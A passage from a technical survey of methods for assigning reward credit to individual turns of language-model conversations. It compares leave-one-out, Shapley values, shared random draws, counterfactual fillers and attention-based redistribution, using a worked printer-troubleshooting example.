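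A likely cause is that servers process language model requests in batches. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which causes tiny rounding differences. These can change the model's choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) measured how much this affects credit for single tokens in answers to school mathematics problems. The experiment replaced a token at a point where the model had nearly chosen another, ran several continuations of each version, and compared how often the answers were right.

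Matteson ran every comparison three times with the same random seeds. The first two runs resumed from the internal state saved when the model generated the original answer. The third had the model process the text again, as VinePPO and C3 do. The two identical runs disagreed on whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 9 to 23 per cent of the cases where at least one run gave a non-zero credit. The rate of disagreement between the third run and the first was 14 to 28 percentage points higher.

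Most of these changes were from zero to a small credit or the reverse, and few credits switched between positive and negative. The errors also showed no consistent direction, so averages over many tokens should be largely unaffected. Picking out the most important tokens is less reliable. When Matteson selected tokens with credits of at least 0.5 in either direction, between 34 and 90 per cent of the selected tokens were the same in the first run and the rereading, depending on the model and settings.

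In one test, all three runs were identical when the software added numbers in a fixed order. Fixing the order makes a result repeatable but not more accurate, since a different seed could still give a different credit. Replacing a whole reply will often have a larger effect than replacing one token, so rounding may matter less for turn credit. It would still be sensible to repeat some measurements unchanged and report how far the credits move.

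### Giving both versions the same luck

Sharing random draws between the original conversation and its altered version can also make credits more accurate. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into TWICE, a training method for search agents. A language model can pick its next token by adding a random number to each candidate's log-probability and choosing the candidate with the largest total. TWICE labels these numbers by turn, line and position, so the turns after an alternative reply can reuse the original run's numbers even if that reply is longer or shorter than the original.

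Each run is still an ordinary sample from the agent, so the credit remains unbiased. But later good or bad luck now tends to affect both runs alike and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes, the variance of the credit falls to 1 − ρ times what it would be with separate draws. Surio and colleagues measured an average ρ of 0.57, so the variance fell to 43 per cent of its value with separate draws.

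The credits were checked against estimates of the true values of 1,036 decisions, each based on 128 runs. TWICE's credit had the wrong sign for 6.9 per cent of the decisions that mattered noticeably, compared with 21.7 per cent for CRR, a method that draws fresh random numbers. The two methods also choose different turns to test, but this explains little of the gap, because the rate was still 20.4 per cent with fresh random numbers and TWICE's choice of turns.

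Shared draws save the most runs when the effect is small. If one reply raises the chance of success by Δ over another, finding out which is better normally takes a number of runs proportional to 1/Δ². With shared draws, the number can be proportional to 1/Δ, provided that the worse reply seldom succeeds on a draw where the better one fails. Halving the effect then doubles the number of runs instead of quadrupling it.

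A 3-billion-parameter agent trained with TWICE answered 42.7 per cent of questions correctly across seven question sets. A version that chose turns the same way but used fresh random numbers reached 41.2 per cent. Compared with GRPO, TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens and VinePPO 3.2 times as many.

Surio and colleagues tested search, online shopping and simulated household tasks, but not open conversation. Their method works best when tools return the same results on a second run. When they randomly replaced 30 per cent of the retrieved passages, ρ fell to 0.36. In a conversation, the user simulator would need shared random draws as well, so the experimenter would have to control how both models pick their tokens. Long conversations would also give the two versions more time to diverge.

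### When leave-one-out is enough

A developer may need only a ranking of what matters most. Lu and colleagues compared the rankings of agents from leave-one-out and Shapley values for several kinds of change to an agent, such as removing it, replacing its model or improving its instructions. The average correlation between the two methods' rankings ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on the kind of change. The methods that average over subsets used 2.2 to 11.9 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. On the research questions, leave-one-out cost $513 instead of $1,417.

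The leave-one-out ranking took less computation than the Shapley ranking and was nearly as useful. Lu and colleagues changed the agents one after another, starting with the highest-ranked, and averaged the team's success rate along the way. That average was only 0.004 lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking, against a typical value of 0.38. *Agent That Matters*, a different paper with almost the same title, also finds that leave-one-out is a reliable substitute for Shapley values in MetaGPT, a simulated software company in which the product manager was indispensable.

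Leave-one-out works well in such teams because they often depend on one essential agent. In the programming team, only one agent could write code, so any subset without it scored zero and both methods ranked it first. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in place and compared how the two methods ranked the others, the correlation fell by 0.113 on average.

The two methods disagreed much more when agents were redundant. In the office tasks, two agents had the same role and tools, so removing either one made little difference, and the correlation between the methods fell to between 0.10 and 0.50. Jiang and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which any one of three agents can do the whole job. Shapley values divide the 14 points equally, at 14/3 each, while leave-one-out gives all three agents zero.

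Conversations probably resemble these cases more than they resemble the programming team, because assistants often restate their advice and summarise earlier answers, while designers usually give agents separate jobs. Park and colleagues found that repetition is common in service dialogues.

Scoring the conversation once more without any assistant turns can reveal some of these problems. If the leave-one-out credits add up to less than the rise from that score to the full conversation's score, as they do in the printer conversation, some turns must be redundant. A matching total is less informative, because redundancy can offset the double counting of turns that depend on each other.

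The next step could be to remove turns two at a time, which takes 190 more scores for 20 turns, still far below a million. Removing the fix and its repeat together would reveal the missing credit, although a third copy of the fix would hide it again.

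## Conversations that could not have happened

Removing turns, singly or in pairs, assumes that the scorer can still judge what is left. Suppose that in the printer conversation the assistant asked whether the printer uses Wi-Fi or a cable, and the user replied, "Wi-Fi, and the light is orange." If we delete the question but keep the reply, the user says that the printer won't connect and then answers a question that nobody asked. No real user and assistant would have produced this text, so it is an incoherent counterfactual.

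The objection to scoring such texts has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Removing a turn creates conversations unlike those the scorer learned from.
2. Scores for such conversations are unreliable.
3. Turn credits are differences between scores, and some of those scores come from such conversations.
4. Turn credits therefore partly measure how badly the edit broke the conversation.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it leaves open how large the error is.

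### How one penalty changes the credits

Suppose the scorer takes 3 points off every conversation that lacks turn 1. The full conversation still scores 8, but the conversation without turn 1 now scores 3 instead of 6.

| Turn | Leave-one-out, ideal scorer | Leave-one-out, with penalty | Shapley, ideal scorer | Shapley, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (question) | 2 | 5 | 1.33 | 4.33 |
| 2 (fix) | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
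| 3 (fix, reworded) | 0 | 0 | 2.33 | 2.33 |

The question's Shapley value rises from the lowest of the three to the highest. Averaging over many subsets does not dilute the error, because Shapley values are additive. Each score is the ideal score plus an error, which is −3 without the question and 0 with it. In every order of adding the turns, the error rises by 3 when the question is added and otherwise stays the same, so it adds exactly 3 points to the question's Shapley value. The credits still satisfy efficiency. They now sum to 9 points because the score with no turns has fallen from 2 to −1.

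A penalty that depends on other turns is harder to trace. Suppose we delete the user's reply along with the question, so that the fix refers to a Wi-Fi connection nobody has mentioned. The scorer takes off 3 points only when a fix appears without the question, and the other scores stay the same. The question's leave-one-out credit is again 5, while the Shapley values become 3.33 for the question and 1.33 for each copy of the fix. Averaging reduces the question's unearned credit from 3 points to 2, but it also takes a point from each copy of the fix, because a copy added before the other two turns triggers the penalty. Checking the sum of the credits would not reveal these errors, because they still add up to the correct total of 6.

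### Do gaps mislead scorers?

Some turns can be removed without breaking the conversation. The printer conversation still reads well without the repeated fix, and people often send two messages in a row. The first premise holds mainly when later text refers back to the missing turn. This problem arises more often with Shapley values than with leave-one-out credit, since 1,013 of the 1,024 coalitions in a ten-turn conversation lack two or more turns.

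The second premise is harder to check. A direct test would delete turns from ordinary conversations and compare a reward model's scores with people's judgements, but a search found no such test. The closest work found, *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025), removed or altered parts of mathematics problems and their solutions. Removing the whole problem changed the scores least, pairing the solution with a different problem changed them more, and changing the numbers in the problem changed them most. These reward models' scores seem to change less when text is missing than when it conflicts with other text. If the same holds for conversations, deleting a turn may distort the score less than replacing it with a placeholder that conflicts with the user's next message.

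Removing steps from a solution changed the scores a lot, but this doesn't show that the scores were wrong, since a solution with half its steps missing is worse. A better check is whether the reward model can still pick out correct answers. Xu and colleagues had a model write several solutions per problem, chose the one the reward model scored highest, and counted how often it was right. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems.

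| Text shown to the reward model | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and full solution | 66.2% | 66.5% |
| Solution without the problem | 65.3% | 66.1% |
| Problem and second half of the solution | 64.4% | 65.5% |

A single solution was right 64.4 per cent of the time, so choosing among four solutions from their second halves alone brought no benefit. The differences are small, but they suggest that scores become less useful as more of the text is missing.

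For turn credit, a consistent error matters more than a random one, because repeated scoring won't remove it. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) show in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* how removal can create such errors in explanations of a model's predictions. They generated data points of 20 numbers each. In 99 per cent of the points, all 20 numbers were noisy readings of the same hidden value, which was 0 or 1. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five were noisy readings of the opposite value. A model learned to identify the outliers perfectly, and the correct explanation was always the first five numbers.

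Frye and colleagues then calculated Shapley values in the usual way, filling in missing numbers from other data points chosen at random. Even with very little noise, there were errors in a quarter of cases, meaning that the five largest credits did not go to the first five numbers. At the highest noise level, this rose to two-thirds. The random filling had created mismatched combinations, which the model flagged as outliers. Fillers that matched the remaining numbers led to far fewer errors. Similarly, a scorer that marks down the printer conversation without its question is reacting to a real break that the experimenter created.

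Some evidence suggests that a gap alone does no harm. When Park and colleagues deleted a single irrelevant turn from each service dialogue, the reader's accuracy did not change on either dataset. But looking up a hotel's price limit is simpler than judging a conversation's quality, and deleting an irrelevant turn does not necessarily leave an unexplained reply.

A similar control could measure how much the break lowers a real scorer's score. The experimenter would add a pointless exchange to the printer conversation, in which the assistant asks what colour the printer is and the user says "grey". They would then delete only the question. Since the question was useless, any fall in the score would come from the break.

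As for the third premise, subtraction removes any error that affects both scores equally. Leave-one-out credit compares an intact conversation with an edited one, so an error caused by the editing affects only one score and doesn't cancel. Many of the comparisons behind a Shapley value are between two edited conversations, so some of these errors cancel, as the penalty for the missing question did for turns 2 and 3 in the first example.

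### Scorers that miss a real change

A scorer can also fail when the edited conversation is coherent. *CAUSE* (Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested programs that read a service dialogue and predict whether the user is satisfied with the system's latest reply. GPT-4 rewrote only that reply to reverse the user's satisfaction, for example by making the system misunderstand a request. Human annotators checked that the new reply fitted the dialogue and that it reversed the user's satisfaction.

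BERT, an older language model trained on labelled dialogues, correctly judged whether users were satisfied in 95.3 per cent of the original MultiWOZ dialogues but only 3.5 per cent of the altered ones. Users were satisfied in 811 of the 851 original dialogues and 19 of the 543 altered ones, so a program that always answered "satisfied" would get exactly these results. Such a scorer would give every turn zero credit, because replacing a good reply with a terrible one would not change its answer. Training BERT on extra copies of the dissatisfied examples raised its accuracy on the altered dialogues to only 12.3 per cent.

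Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter LLM that saw only a few labelled examples, correctly judged 73.8 per cent of the original dialogues and 89.0 per cent of the altered ones. Of the pairs in which it judged at least one version correctly, it judged both correctly in 73 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for BERT. The paired figure is more relevant to turn credit, which depends on comparing two versions of the same conversation.

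But the altered replies were probably easier to judge than real failures. Going by the paper's accuracy and recall figures, Zephyr identified 465 of the 524 unsatisfactory replies in the altered set (89 per cent) but only 15 of the 40 in the original set (38 per cent). An LLM judge that detects blatant failures may still miss the ordinary differences between replies.

### What later speakers read

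If the conversation continues after an edit, the assistant and the user also have to respond to the altered text. Chen and colleagues analyse this effect in their teams of agents, whose scoring program never reads the messages. They consider what happens when they replace one agent's contribution with an empty or neutral "null message".

Let V be the final score to expect, given what a later agent reads. The offset that the null message introduces is

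B = (average V with the agent's own messages) − (average V with the null message).

Proposition 1 of their paper first shows how different the later agent's reading becomes. It uses the total variation distance, which is 0 when two sources produce the same texts equally often and 1 when they never produce the same text. If the later agent reads the message word for word, this distance is at least 1 minus the probability that the first agent would have written the null message itself. Agents hardly ever send empty messages, so the distance is close to 1. The proposition then limits the size of the offset:

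|B| ≤ (highest V − lowest V) × total variation distance.

This is only an upper limit. If the team solves the problem no matter what the later agent reads, V never changes and the offset is zero, even if the null message looks very strange.

More runs don't shrink the offset, because it is a difference between two true averages. Extra runs only measure each average more precisely.

The offset also doesn't change the ranking of alternatives at the same turn. If Q(a) is the average final score after message a, then

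Q(a) − Q(null) = [Q(a) − average Q of the agent's own messages] + B,

and B is the same for every a. At another turn B will usually be different, which distorts comparisons between turns. In the printer conversation, suppose that replacing the question with "Acknowledged" annoys the user and lowers the average final score to 5. The other averages are the same as before.

| | Question (turn 1) | Fix (turn 2) |
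|---|---|---|
| Average after the actual reply | 7.4 | 8 |
| Average after the assistant's own possible replies | 6.4 | 7.4 |
| Average after "Acknowledged" | 5 | 8 |
| Credit against its own possible replies | 1 | 0.6 |
| Credit against "Acknowledged" | 2.4 | 0 |

The offsets are +1.4 at turn 1 and −0.6 at turn 2, so the question's lead over the fix grows from 0.4 to 2.4 points. At turn 2, the right fix beats a wrong one by 6 points under either comparison. Chen and colleagues treat the offset as a bias because they want to know how much better a message was than usual. It isn't a bias for a developer who only wants to know whether the conversation needed a useful reply at that turn.

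Chen and colleagues measured the offset on 150 competition problems, using a team that also had a Verifier to check the Actor's solution. They replaced the Reasoner's plan with an empty message. In 52 problems, the plan had an above-median influence on the final answer and the alternative plans differed in how often they led to success. Ignoring its sign, the offset averaged 0.20 on these problems and 0.135 on the other 98, on a scale from 0 to 1. The signed average for the 52 problems was only +0.02 because positive and negative values largely cancelled.

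An offset of 0.20 could easily reverse a comparison between two turns, but some of it must be sampling noise, because a noisy estimate usually differs from zero even when the true offset is zero. If the team succeeded half the time and each average came from 16 runs, noise alone would produce offsets with an average size of about 0.14. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the offsets roughly cancel over many problems than that they are large in any one. A fixed placeholder gave much the same results as an empty message (p = 0.92).

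A shorter history could also affect later replies, apart from any loss of content. But Li and colleagues found that matching their "Acknowledged" placeholders to the original length made almost no difference to the scores (95 per cent confidence interval −0.039 to +0.035), so shortening alone can't explain why scores rose when they replaced the earlier replies.

This doesn't rule out an effect of incoherence, because the short and long versions have the same meaningless word in the same places. Li and colleagues also note that the repeated filler is itself a very regular pattern. The scores are for new final answers, so the test doesn't show how a reward model would rate the odd-looking transcript. But scores rose on average, so strange histories don't always make an assistant perform worse.

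The effect of deletion may depend heavily on the assistant. Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, deleted models' private reasoning from earlier turns of tool-using sessions but kept their actions and the results. Across eight models, the effect on the success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, and model size didn't explain the difference. A removal rule that works for one assistant therefore needs checking again before it is used on another.

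### Repairing the conversation

There are several ways to make an edited conversation more coherent, but each of them also changes what the credit measures.

| Repair | What it fixes | What the credit then measures |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the user's reply too | The answer without a question | The value of the whole exchange |
| Mark the gap with a placeholder | The impression that the assistant said nothing | The value of seeing the actual text, given that some reply stood there |
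| Rewrite the surrounding text | References to the missing turn | The difference between the two versions, including all the rewriting |
| Resample the turn and continue | The mismatch between the new turn and what follows | How much better the reply was than the assistant's usual ones |
| Average over replies that fit the rest | The mismatch on both sides of the gap | What the turn adds to what the rest already reveals |

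Removing the whole exchange often only moves the incoherence to another point in the conversation. Once the question and reply are both gone, the fix still refers to a Wi-Fi connection that nobody has mentioned. Removing whole exchanges works best when the rest of the conversation never uses them, but those are also the exchanges whose removal matters least.

A marked placeholder, like the one LOTAPO uses for searches, suits an LLM judge better than an ordinary reward model, because the experimenter can instruct the judge not to penalise the gap. But the judge may infer what was removed. For example, the reply "Wi-Fi, and the light is orange" makes it fairly obvious that the assistant asked about the connection. If the judge scores the conversation as though that question were still there, removing it does not lower the score.

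Rewriting needs human checks. In *CAUSE*, GPT-4's rewrites reversed the user's satisfaction in only 63.8 per cent of cases on MultiWOZ and 80.3 per cent on SGD. GPT-4 was better at spoiling good replies than at improving bad ones. Its attempts to improve bad replies worked 47.5 per cent of the time on MultiWOZ and 14.5 per cent on SGD. All of these were the easiest cases, because each edit was to the end of the dialogue and left no later turns to repair. Abolghasemi and colleagues say that creating a counterfactual version of a whole dialogue would need more complicated methods.

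Resampling gives the most natural text, and it avoids the offset in Proposition 1 because the comparison contains no null message. But it can't show what would have happened if the assistant had offered nothing useful, unless the assistant sometimes does that anyway. It also makes the conversation's realism depend on the simulated user.

### Should a filler fit the rest of the conversation?

The last repair in the table is the subject of a long-running dispute about Shapley values for model predictions. A model that needs 20 inputs can't run on 12, so something has to stand in for the rest. *InstaSHAP* (2025) lists the three most popular choices: a fixed reference value, values drawn without regard to the known inputs, and values drawn to fit them. For known inputs x_S and a model f, the last two are

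v(S) = E[ f(x_S, other inputs) ], with the other inputs drawn independently of x_S, and

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, other inputs) | x_S ], with the other inputs drawn from cases that match x_S.

A placeholder such as "Acknowledged" corresponds to the fixed reference value. The independent version would fill the gap in the printer conversation with a reply from an unrelated conversation, such as a recipe, while the matching version would use a reply that leads naturally to "Wi-Fi, and the light is orange".

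*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for the independent version. Its example is a model with two inputs that outputs the first one. The inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. With matching fillers, knowing either input reveals the output, so v is 0.5 for no inputs and 1 for every other set. Each input therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25, which gives the second input half the credit even though the model never uses it. With independent fillers, the first input gets 0.5 and the second gets 0.

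Janzing and colleagues explain this with the distinction between observing and intervening. Seeing that an input is 1 tells us something about the other inputs, whereas setting it to 1 by hand doesn't. They say that to find out what a model responds to, we should intervene on its inputs, even if the resulting combinations never occur in reality.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) found the same problem in a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but matching fillers gave credit to all seven. Sundararajan and Najmi favour a fixed reference value, and prove that it is the only method with a particular set of desirable properties. They concede that it tends to create more unrealistic inputs than the main alternative they study, which changes all the inputs together, gradually.

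They also show that if no other recorded case shares any exact value with the case under study, every input gets equal credit, whatever the model does. Fixing any single input leaves only the original case, so the first input in each order gets all the credit, and averaging over the orders gives every input an equal share. Almost any assistant turn longer than a few words is unique, so taking fillers from recorded conversations that contain the same turns would credit every turn equally. A language model would have to write the fillers instead, and the credits would depend on which model is used.

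Frye and colleagues defend matching fillers because independent fillers can give different explanations for two models that agree on all realistic inputs and differ only on impossible ones. They trained a network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then retrained it to suppress its direct use of sex. The two versions agreed on 98.5 per cent of the data, but with independent fillers the credit for sex fell to zero in the retrained version. Matching fillers gave similar explanations for both. The retrained version could still infer sex from the other inputs, so an auditor using independent fillers would have missed the remaining bias.

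More recent work tends to agree with Frye and colleagues. *shapr* (2025) warns that independent fillers can mislead when inputs depend strongly on each other. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls matching fillers the standard approach but adds that their distribution is usually unknown. Heskes and colleagues offer a third option, which uses knowledge of what causes what to separate an input's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other inputs.

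The argument from intervention is much weaker for turn credit. Janzing and colleagues want to explain the model itself, and if a reward model takes off 3 points for a missing question, that penalty is a fact about the reward model. Someone assessing the assistant doesn't want that penalty included in a turn's credit.

But a matching filler can restore what the experimenter removed. Nearly every reply that fits before "Wi-Fi, and the light is orange" is a question about the connection, so the score would stay at 8 and the original question's leave-one-out credit would fall from 2 to 0.

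The user's reply reveals the missing question, so a filler should match only the conversation before the missing turn. The filler then can't reconstruct that turn from later replies, but everything after it has to be rewritten, which turns the repair into resampling. SAVOIR generates a new continuation but leaves gaps in the earlier history, so its simulated speakers start from a conversation that may not make sense.

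## Dividing the score by attention weights instead

Attention redistribution avoids incoherent counterfactuals by leaving the conversation unchanged. The reward model scores it once, and the method divides that score among the turns according to the model's attention weight on each one.

### How the division works

Most reward models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer keeps an internal state, a list of numbers, for each token, and every layer updates these states. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another. The receiving token's state produces a query q, and each token i that it can read from produces a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights:

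α_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / the sum of exp(q · k_j / √d) over all readable tokens j,

where d is the length of the query. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The receiving token then gets the average of the values, weighted by α. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads, and each head has its own weights.

Since the score comes from the last token's state, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take the last layer's weights at that token and average them over the heads. They keep only the weights on tokens that the assistant wrote and rescale these to add up to 1. If a_i is the rescaled weight of token i and r is the score, then

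credit of token i = a_i × r

credit of turn t = r × (the sum of a_i over the tokens in turn t).

Chan and colleagues tested this only on single responses, but the second formula extends it to conversations. Each assistant token belongs to exactly one turn, so the turn credits add up to r.

The table applies this to the printer conversation, which scored 8, with invented attention weights.

| | User's messages | Turn 1 (question) | Turn 2 (fix) | Turn 3 (fix, reworded) |
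|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Rescaled weight | – | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Turn credit | – | 0.8 | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Chan and colleagues' method credits individual tokens, so the reward model and the assistant must split text into the same tokens. Crediting whole turns removes this requirement, because the start and end of a turn can be found in any reward model's tokens.

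Requesting attention weights from standard software can force it to use a slower form of attention and store a weight for every pair of tokens. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026), a method for tracing where the claims in a conversation came from, instead saves the internal states and recalculates only the weights it needs. Turn credit would need only the weights at a single token. Dividing the score by attention weights also requires a scorer whose attention the developer can inspect, which rules out people, task checks and LLM judges available only through a company's interface.

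### How much better than equal shares?

Chan and colleagues compared their method, Attention Based Credit, with giving the whole reward at the end of the response and with dividing the reward equally among the tokens. The tasks were continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising Reddit posts, and answering a single user message helpfully. The table gives the average reward during training, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

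| Task | Attention | Equal shares | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.32 ± 0.16 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 7.21 ± 0.39 |
| Summaries | 9.18 ± 0.17 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.03 ± 0.13 |
| Single answers | 6.55 ± 0.04 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 5.78 ± 0.14 |

Attention weights beat equal shares by a large margin only on film reviews. On the task closest to conversation, answering a user, equal shares achieve 0.66 of attention's 0.77-point advantage over a single final reward. Most of that advantage therefore comes from spreading the reward across the words rather than from giving some words more than others.

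A test with longer film reviews supports the same conclusion. When Chan and colleagues raised the required length from 20–30 tokens to 140–160, training with a single final reward became unstable and often moved away from a good solution after reaching it. Training stayed stable with every method that spread the reward out, including dividing it equally.

In AlpacaEval, an automated test in which a GPT model compares answers, the attention-trained assistant beat the one trained with a single final reward in 69.3 per cent of cases. The test did not include an assistant trained with equal shares, so it can't measure how much of the advantage was due to attention.

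### Every turn gets the same sign

Attention weights are never negative, so every turn's credit has the same sign as the score. Suppose the assistant ends the printer conversation with an insult instead of repeating the fix, and the score falls from 8 to 5. If the insult has the same attention weight as the repeat did, it gets 3 of the 5 points, more than the question and the fix together. Its leave-one-out credit would be 5 − 8 = −3.

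Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that a text with both good and bad parts will have a total closer to zero, so its credits will be small and have less effect on training. But a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If every score were 10 points lower, the original printer conversation would score −2 and its turns would get −0.2, −0.6 and −1.2, so the repeat would get the most blame instead of the most credit.

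Dividing a difference between scores avoids the problem of the arbitrary zero. The printer conversation scores 6 points more than it would with no assistant turns, and the same weights divide this difference into 0.6, 1.8 and 3.6. This requires one extra score, which again comes from an altered conversation.

Subtracting the average score of other runs from the same opening, as GRPO does, avoids even that. If the average is 6, the conversation with the insult is 1 point below it, and the insult gets −0.6. The insult now gets most of the blame, as it should, but the fix still gets −0.3 although nothing was wrong with it.

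It is less clear how much the missing signs matter in training. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, could tell which tokens raised a score and which lowered it, but got better results when they ignored the difference. They trained models to solve mathematics problems, using a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. They then estimated how much each step's score would change if a padding token, a neutral filler, replaced one of its tokens:

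effect of token i ≈ (gradient of the score at token i) · (token i − padding token).

In this formula, each token stands for the list of numbers that represents it in the model, and the gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in those numbers. One forward pass over the solution and one backward pass through the network give the estimates for all the tokens in a step. This takes more computation than reading attention weights, but far less than replacing the tokens one at a time.

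The unsigned version gives every token the step's reward plus a bonus proportional to the size of the token's effect. The signed version adds the bonus if the token raised the score and subtracts it if the token lowered the score. For example, if a good step has a reward of 1 and a token accounts for 40 per cent of the total influence, the bonus is 0.2 at the paper's default strength of 0.5. A token that raised the score gets 1.2 in both versions, while one that lowered it gets 1.2 in the unsigned version and 0.8 in the signed version.

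| Reward for each token | Average accuracy on seven mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| The step's reward only | 50.6% |
| With a signed bonus | 52.6% |
| With a bonus that ignores signs | 53.8% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the signed version may do worse because the positive and negative amounts within a step don't balance. They give no error bars, and the choice of replacement token made a bigger difference than the signs did. Accuracy fell to 50.3 per cent when they replaced tokens with the end-of-reply marker instead of padding.

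This result only weakly supports using attention, because its sizes come from estimated effects rather than attention weights. More importantly, the process reward model had already given each step its own sign, so a bad step still lost reward. Splitting a conversation's single score by attention weights would give the insult and the fix the same sign.

### Weight gathers at the end

Attention also tends to concentrate on punctuation and special tokens. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a film review that begins "While some scenes were initially disturbing to sit through" and ends by calling the film powerful and moving. Dividing the reward by attention gives a large share to the final full stop and almost nothing to the earlier words. SCAR's own method, based on Shapley values, gives "moving" 4.0 points, "powerful" 2.2, and "disturbing to sit through" negative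 credit.

Summing the weights over larger pieces of text reduces the problem. In a small test with about 60 claims from each of two collections of conversations, Tang and colleagues found that they could trace sources more accurately with attention when they scored whole sentences instead of single words. Summing by turn helps in a similar way, because weight on a full stop in the middle of turn 2 still counts towards turn 2.

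It doesn't help with weight on the last tokens when they belong to the assistant's final turn. In the printer conversation, that turn is the repeat, which added nothing. A developer could leave out the last few tokens before rescaling the weights. But if the model had already gathered information from the whole conversation into those tokens, the remaining weights would reflect only a small part of how it reached the score.

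Adding up attention weights by turn also favours long turns. If attention were spread evenly over the assistant's words, a 60-token fix would get four times the credit of a 15-token question. Tang and colleagues reduce this effect by giving each turn the value of its highest-scoring sentence. Using those values for turn credit would require rescaling them to add up to the score.

### The last layer sees only the last step

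The last layer's attention weights describe only the final stage of the calculation. Earlier layers have already moved information between tokens, so the state of a word in turn 2 can contain information from turn 1. Chan and colleagues chose the last layer because they considered it the most relevant to the score, and they left other layers and individual heads for later work. Cao and colleagues object that much of the processing that determines the score happens in intermediate layers.

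Tang and colleagues instead average the weights over all layers and heads. They also tested AT2, which learns how much each head should count by removing parts of the text. In their full method, AT2 scored only about 2 points higher than the plain average on a 100-point scale. Choosing the right heads may therefore matter less than one might expect, although they did not test the last layer alone.

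A second kind of indirect influence is a turn's effect on what is said later in the conversation. A reward model could give a large attention weight to the printer fix and almost none to the clarifying question that made the fix possible.

Tang and colleagues give an example from airline customer service in which the assistant's final claim is that a customer's travel insurance will provide a full refund. The assistant had worked this out earlier from the customer's health reason for cancelling and an insurance field in the booking. But attention at the final claim falls mainly on the turn just before it, which confirms the cancellation and doesn't mention insurance.

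To find such chains, Tokengeist repeats the attention measurement. It starts from a claim, finds the earlier turns that received the most attention, up to three, and measures what each of those turns attended to. It goes back up to eight steps and stops a branch when it reaches a user message or the system's instructions. When it reaches a tool call's result, it goes directly to the turn that made the call.

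In ConFETTI, a collection of conversations with tool-using assistants, a single measurement was enough to identify 65 per cent of the sources that were within four turns of the claim and one step from it. For sources within four turns but two or three steps back, the figure was only 30 per cent. Repeating the measurement raised these figures to 90 and 91 per cent. Attention Based Credit uses a single measurement, so it would probably miss much of what a clarifying question contributes. Tracing the chain would reveal the question's role, but Tokengeist doesn't include a rule for dividing points among the turns in a chain.

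### A weight is not an effect

Researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's output well before anyone used them to divide rewards for language models. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter responded the same year with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Cao and colleagues cite both papers when they say that using attention weights to assign credit is disputed.

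The formula for attention shows one reason for doubt. A token's weight determines how much of its value goes into the average, but the effect on the score also depends on what that value contains. In a simplified model that calculates the score directly from the average, with a list of numbers u, token i contributes

α_i × (u · v_i).

A token with a weight of 0.4 and u · v_i = 0.5 contributes 0.2 points. Another with a weight of 0.1 and u · v_i = 6 contributes 0.6. Attention redistribution would give the first token four times as much credit as the second, although it contributed a third as much. The factor u · v_i can also be negative, so a token can lower the score despite its positive weight.

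Even these exact contributions would not show how the score changes when a turn is removed. If we remove the repeat from the printer conversation, the reward model can attend to the original fix instead, and the score stays at 8. Leave-one-out credit depends on how the model processes this shortened conversation, which attention weights from the full conversation don't show.

In their Turn Surgery experiments, Li and colleagues replaced single assistant turns with "Acknowledged", making 603 replacements in 118 conversations about function calls, coding and describing data. They compared the effects with how much attention Qwen3-14B, the assistant in these conversations, paid to each turn before the replacement. The amount of attention did not distinguish turns whose replacement raised the final score from turns whose replacement changed nothing.

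Changes in attention were not a reliable sign either. After a turn was replaced, the change in how much the model attended to its earlier replies was related to the replacement's effect only for function calls. In a separate set of data-description conversations, the two were almost unrelated, but blocking the model from attending to the replaced turn revealed a difference. Intervening on attention may therefore be more informative than measuring it, but blocking a turn requires another run, which gives up the method's main advantage.

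These results are a warning about reading attention weights as effects, but they don't directly test a reward model, whose attention can differ in usefulness from an assistant's. When Chan and colleagues divided the reward by the attention of the model writing the film reviews, the results were roughly the same as with a single final reward. Only dividing it by the reward model's attention gave a clear improvement.

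### Attention against ablation

Attention does better when the aim is to find where information came from. Tang and colleagues compared it with ContextCite, which hides random sets of sentences from a model and measures how the probability of a claim changes. ContextCite fits a simple sum to the results, much as KernelSHAP does, but tends to give most sentences a score of zero.

The benchmark contains 3,970 claims from 685 conversations, each with a record of the earlier turns it depends on. The table averages results over four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. "Links" measures how well a method recovered which turn drew on which, from 0 to 100, penalising both missing and false links. "Original sources" is the percentage of starting points the method found, such as the user message that first stated a fact.

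| Data and method | Measure | Attention | ContextCite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConFETTI, single measurement | Links | 38.4 | 38.1 |
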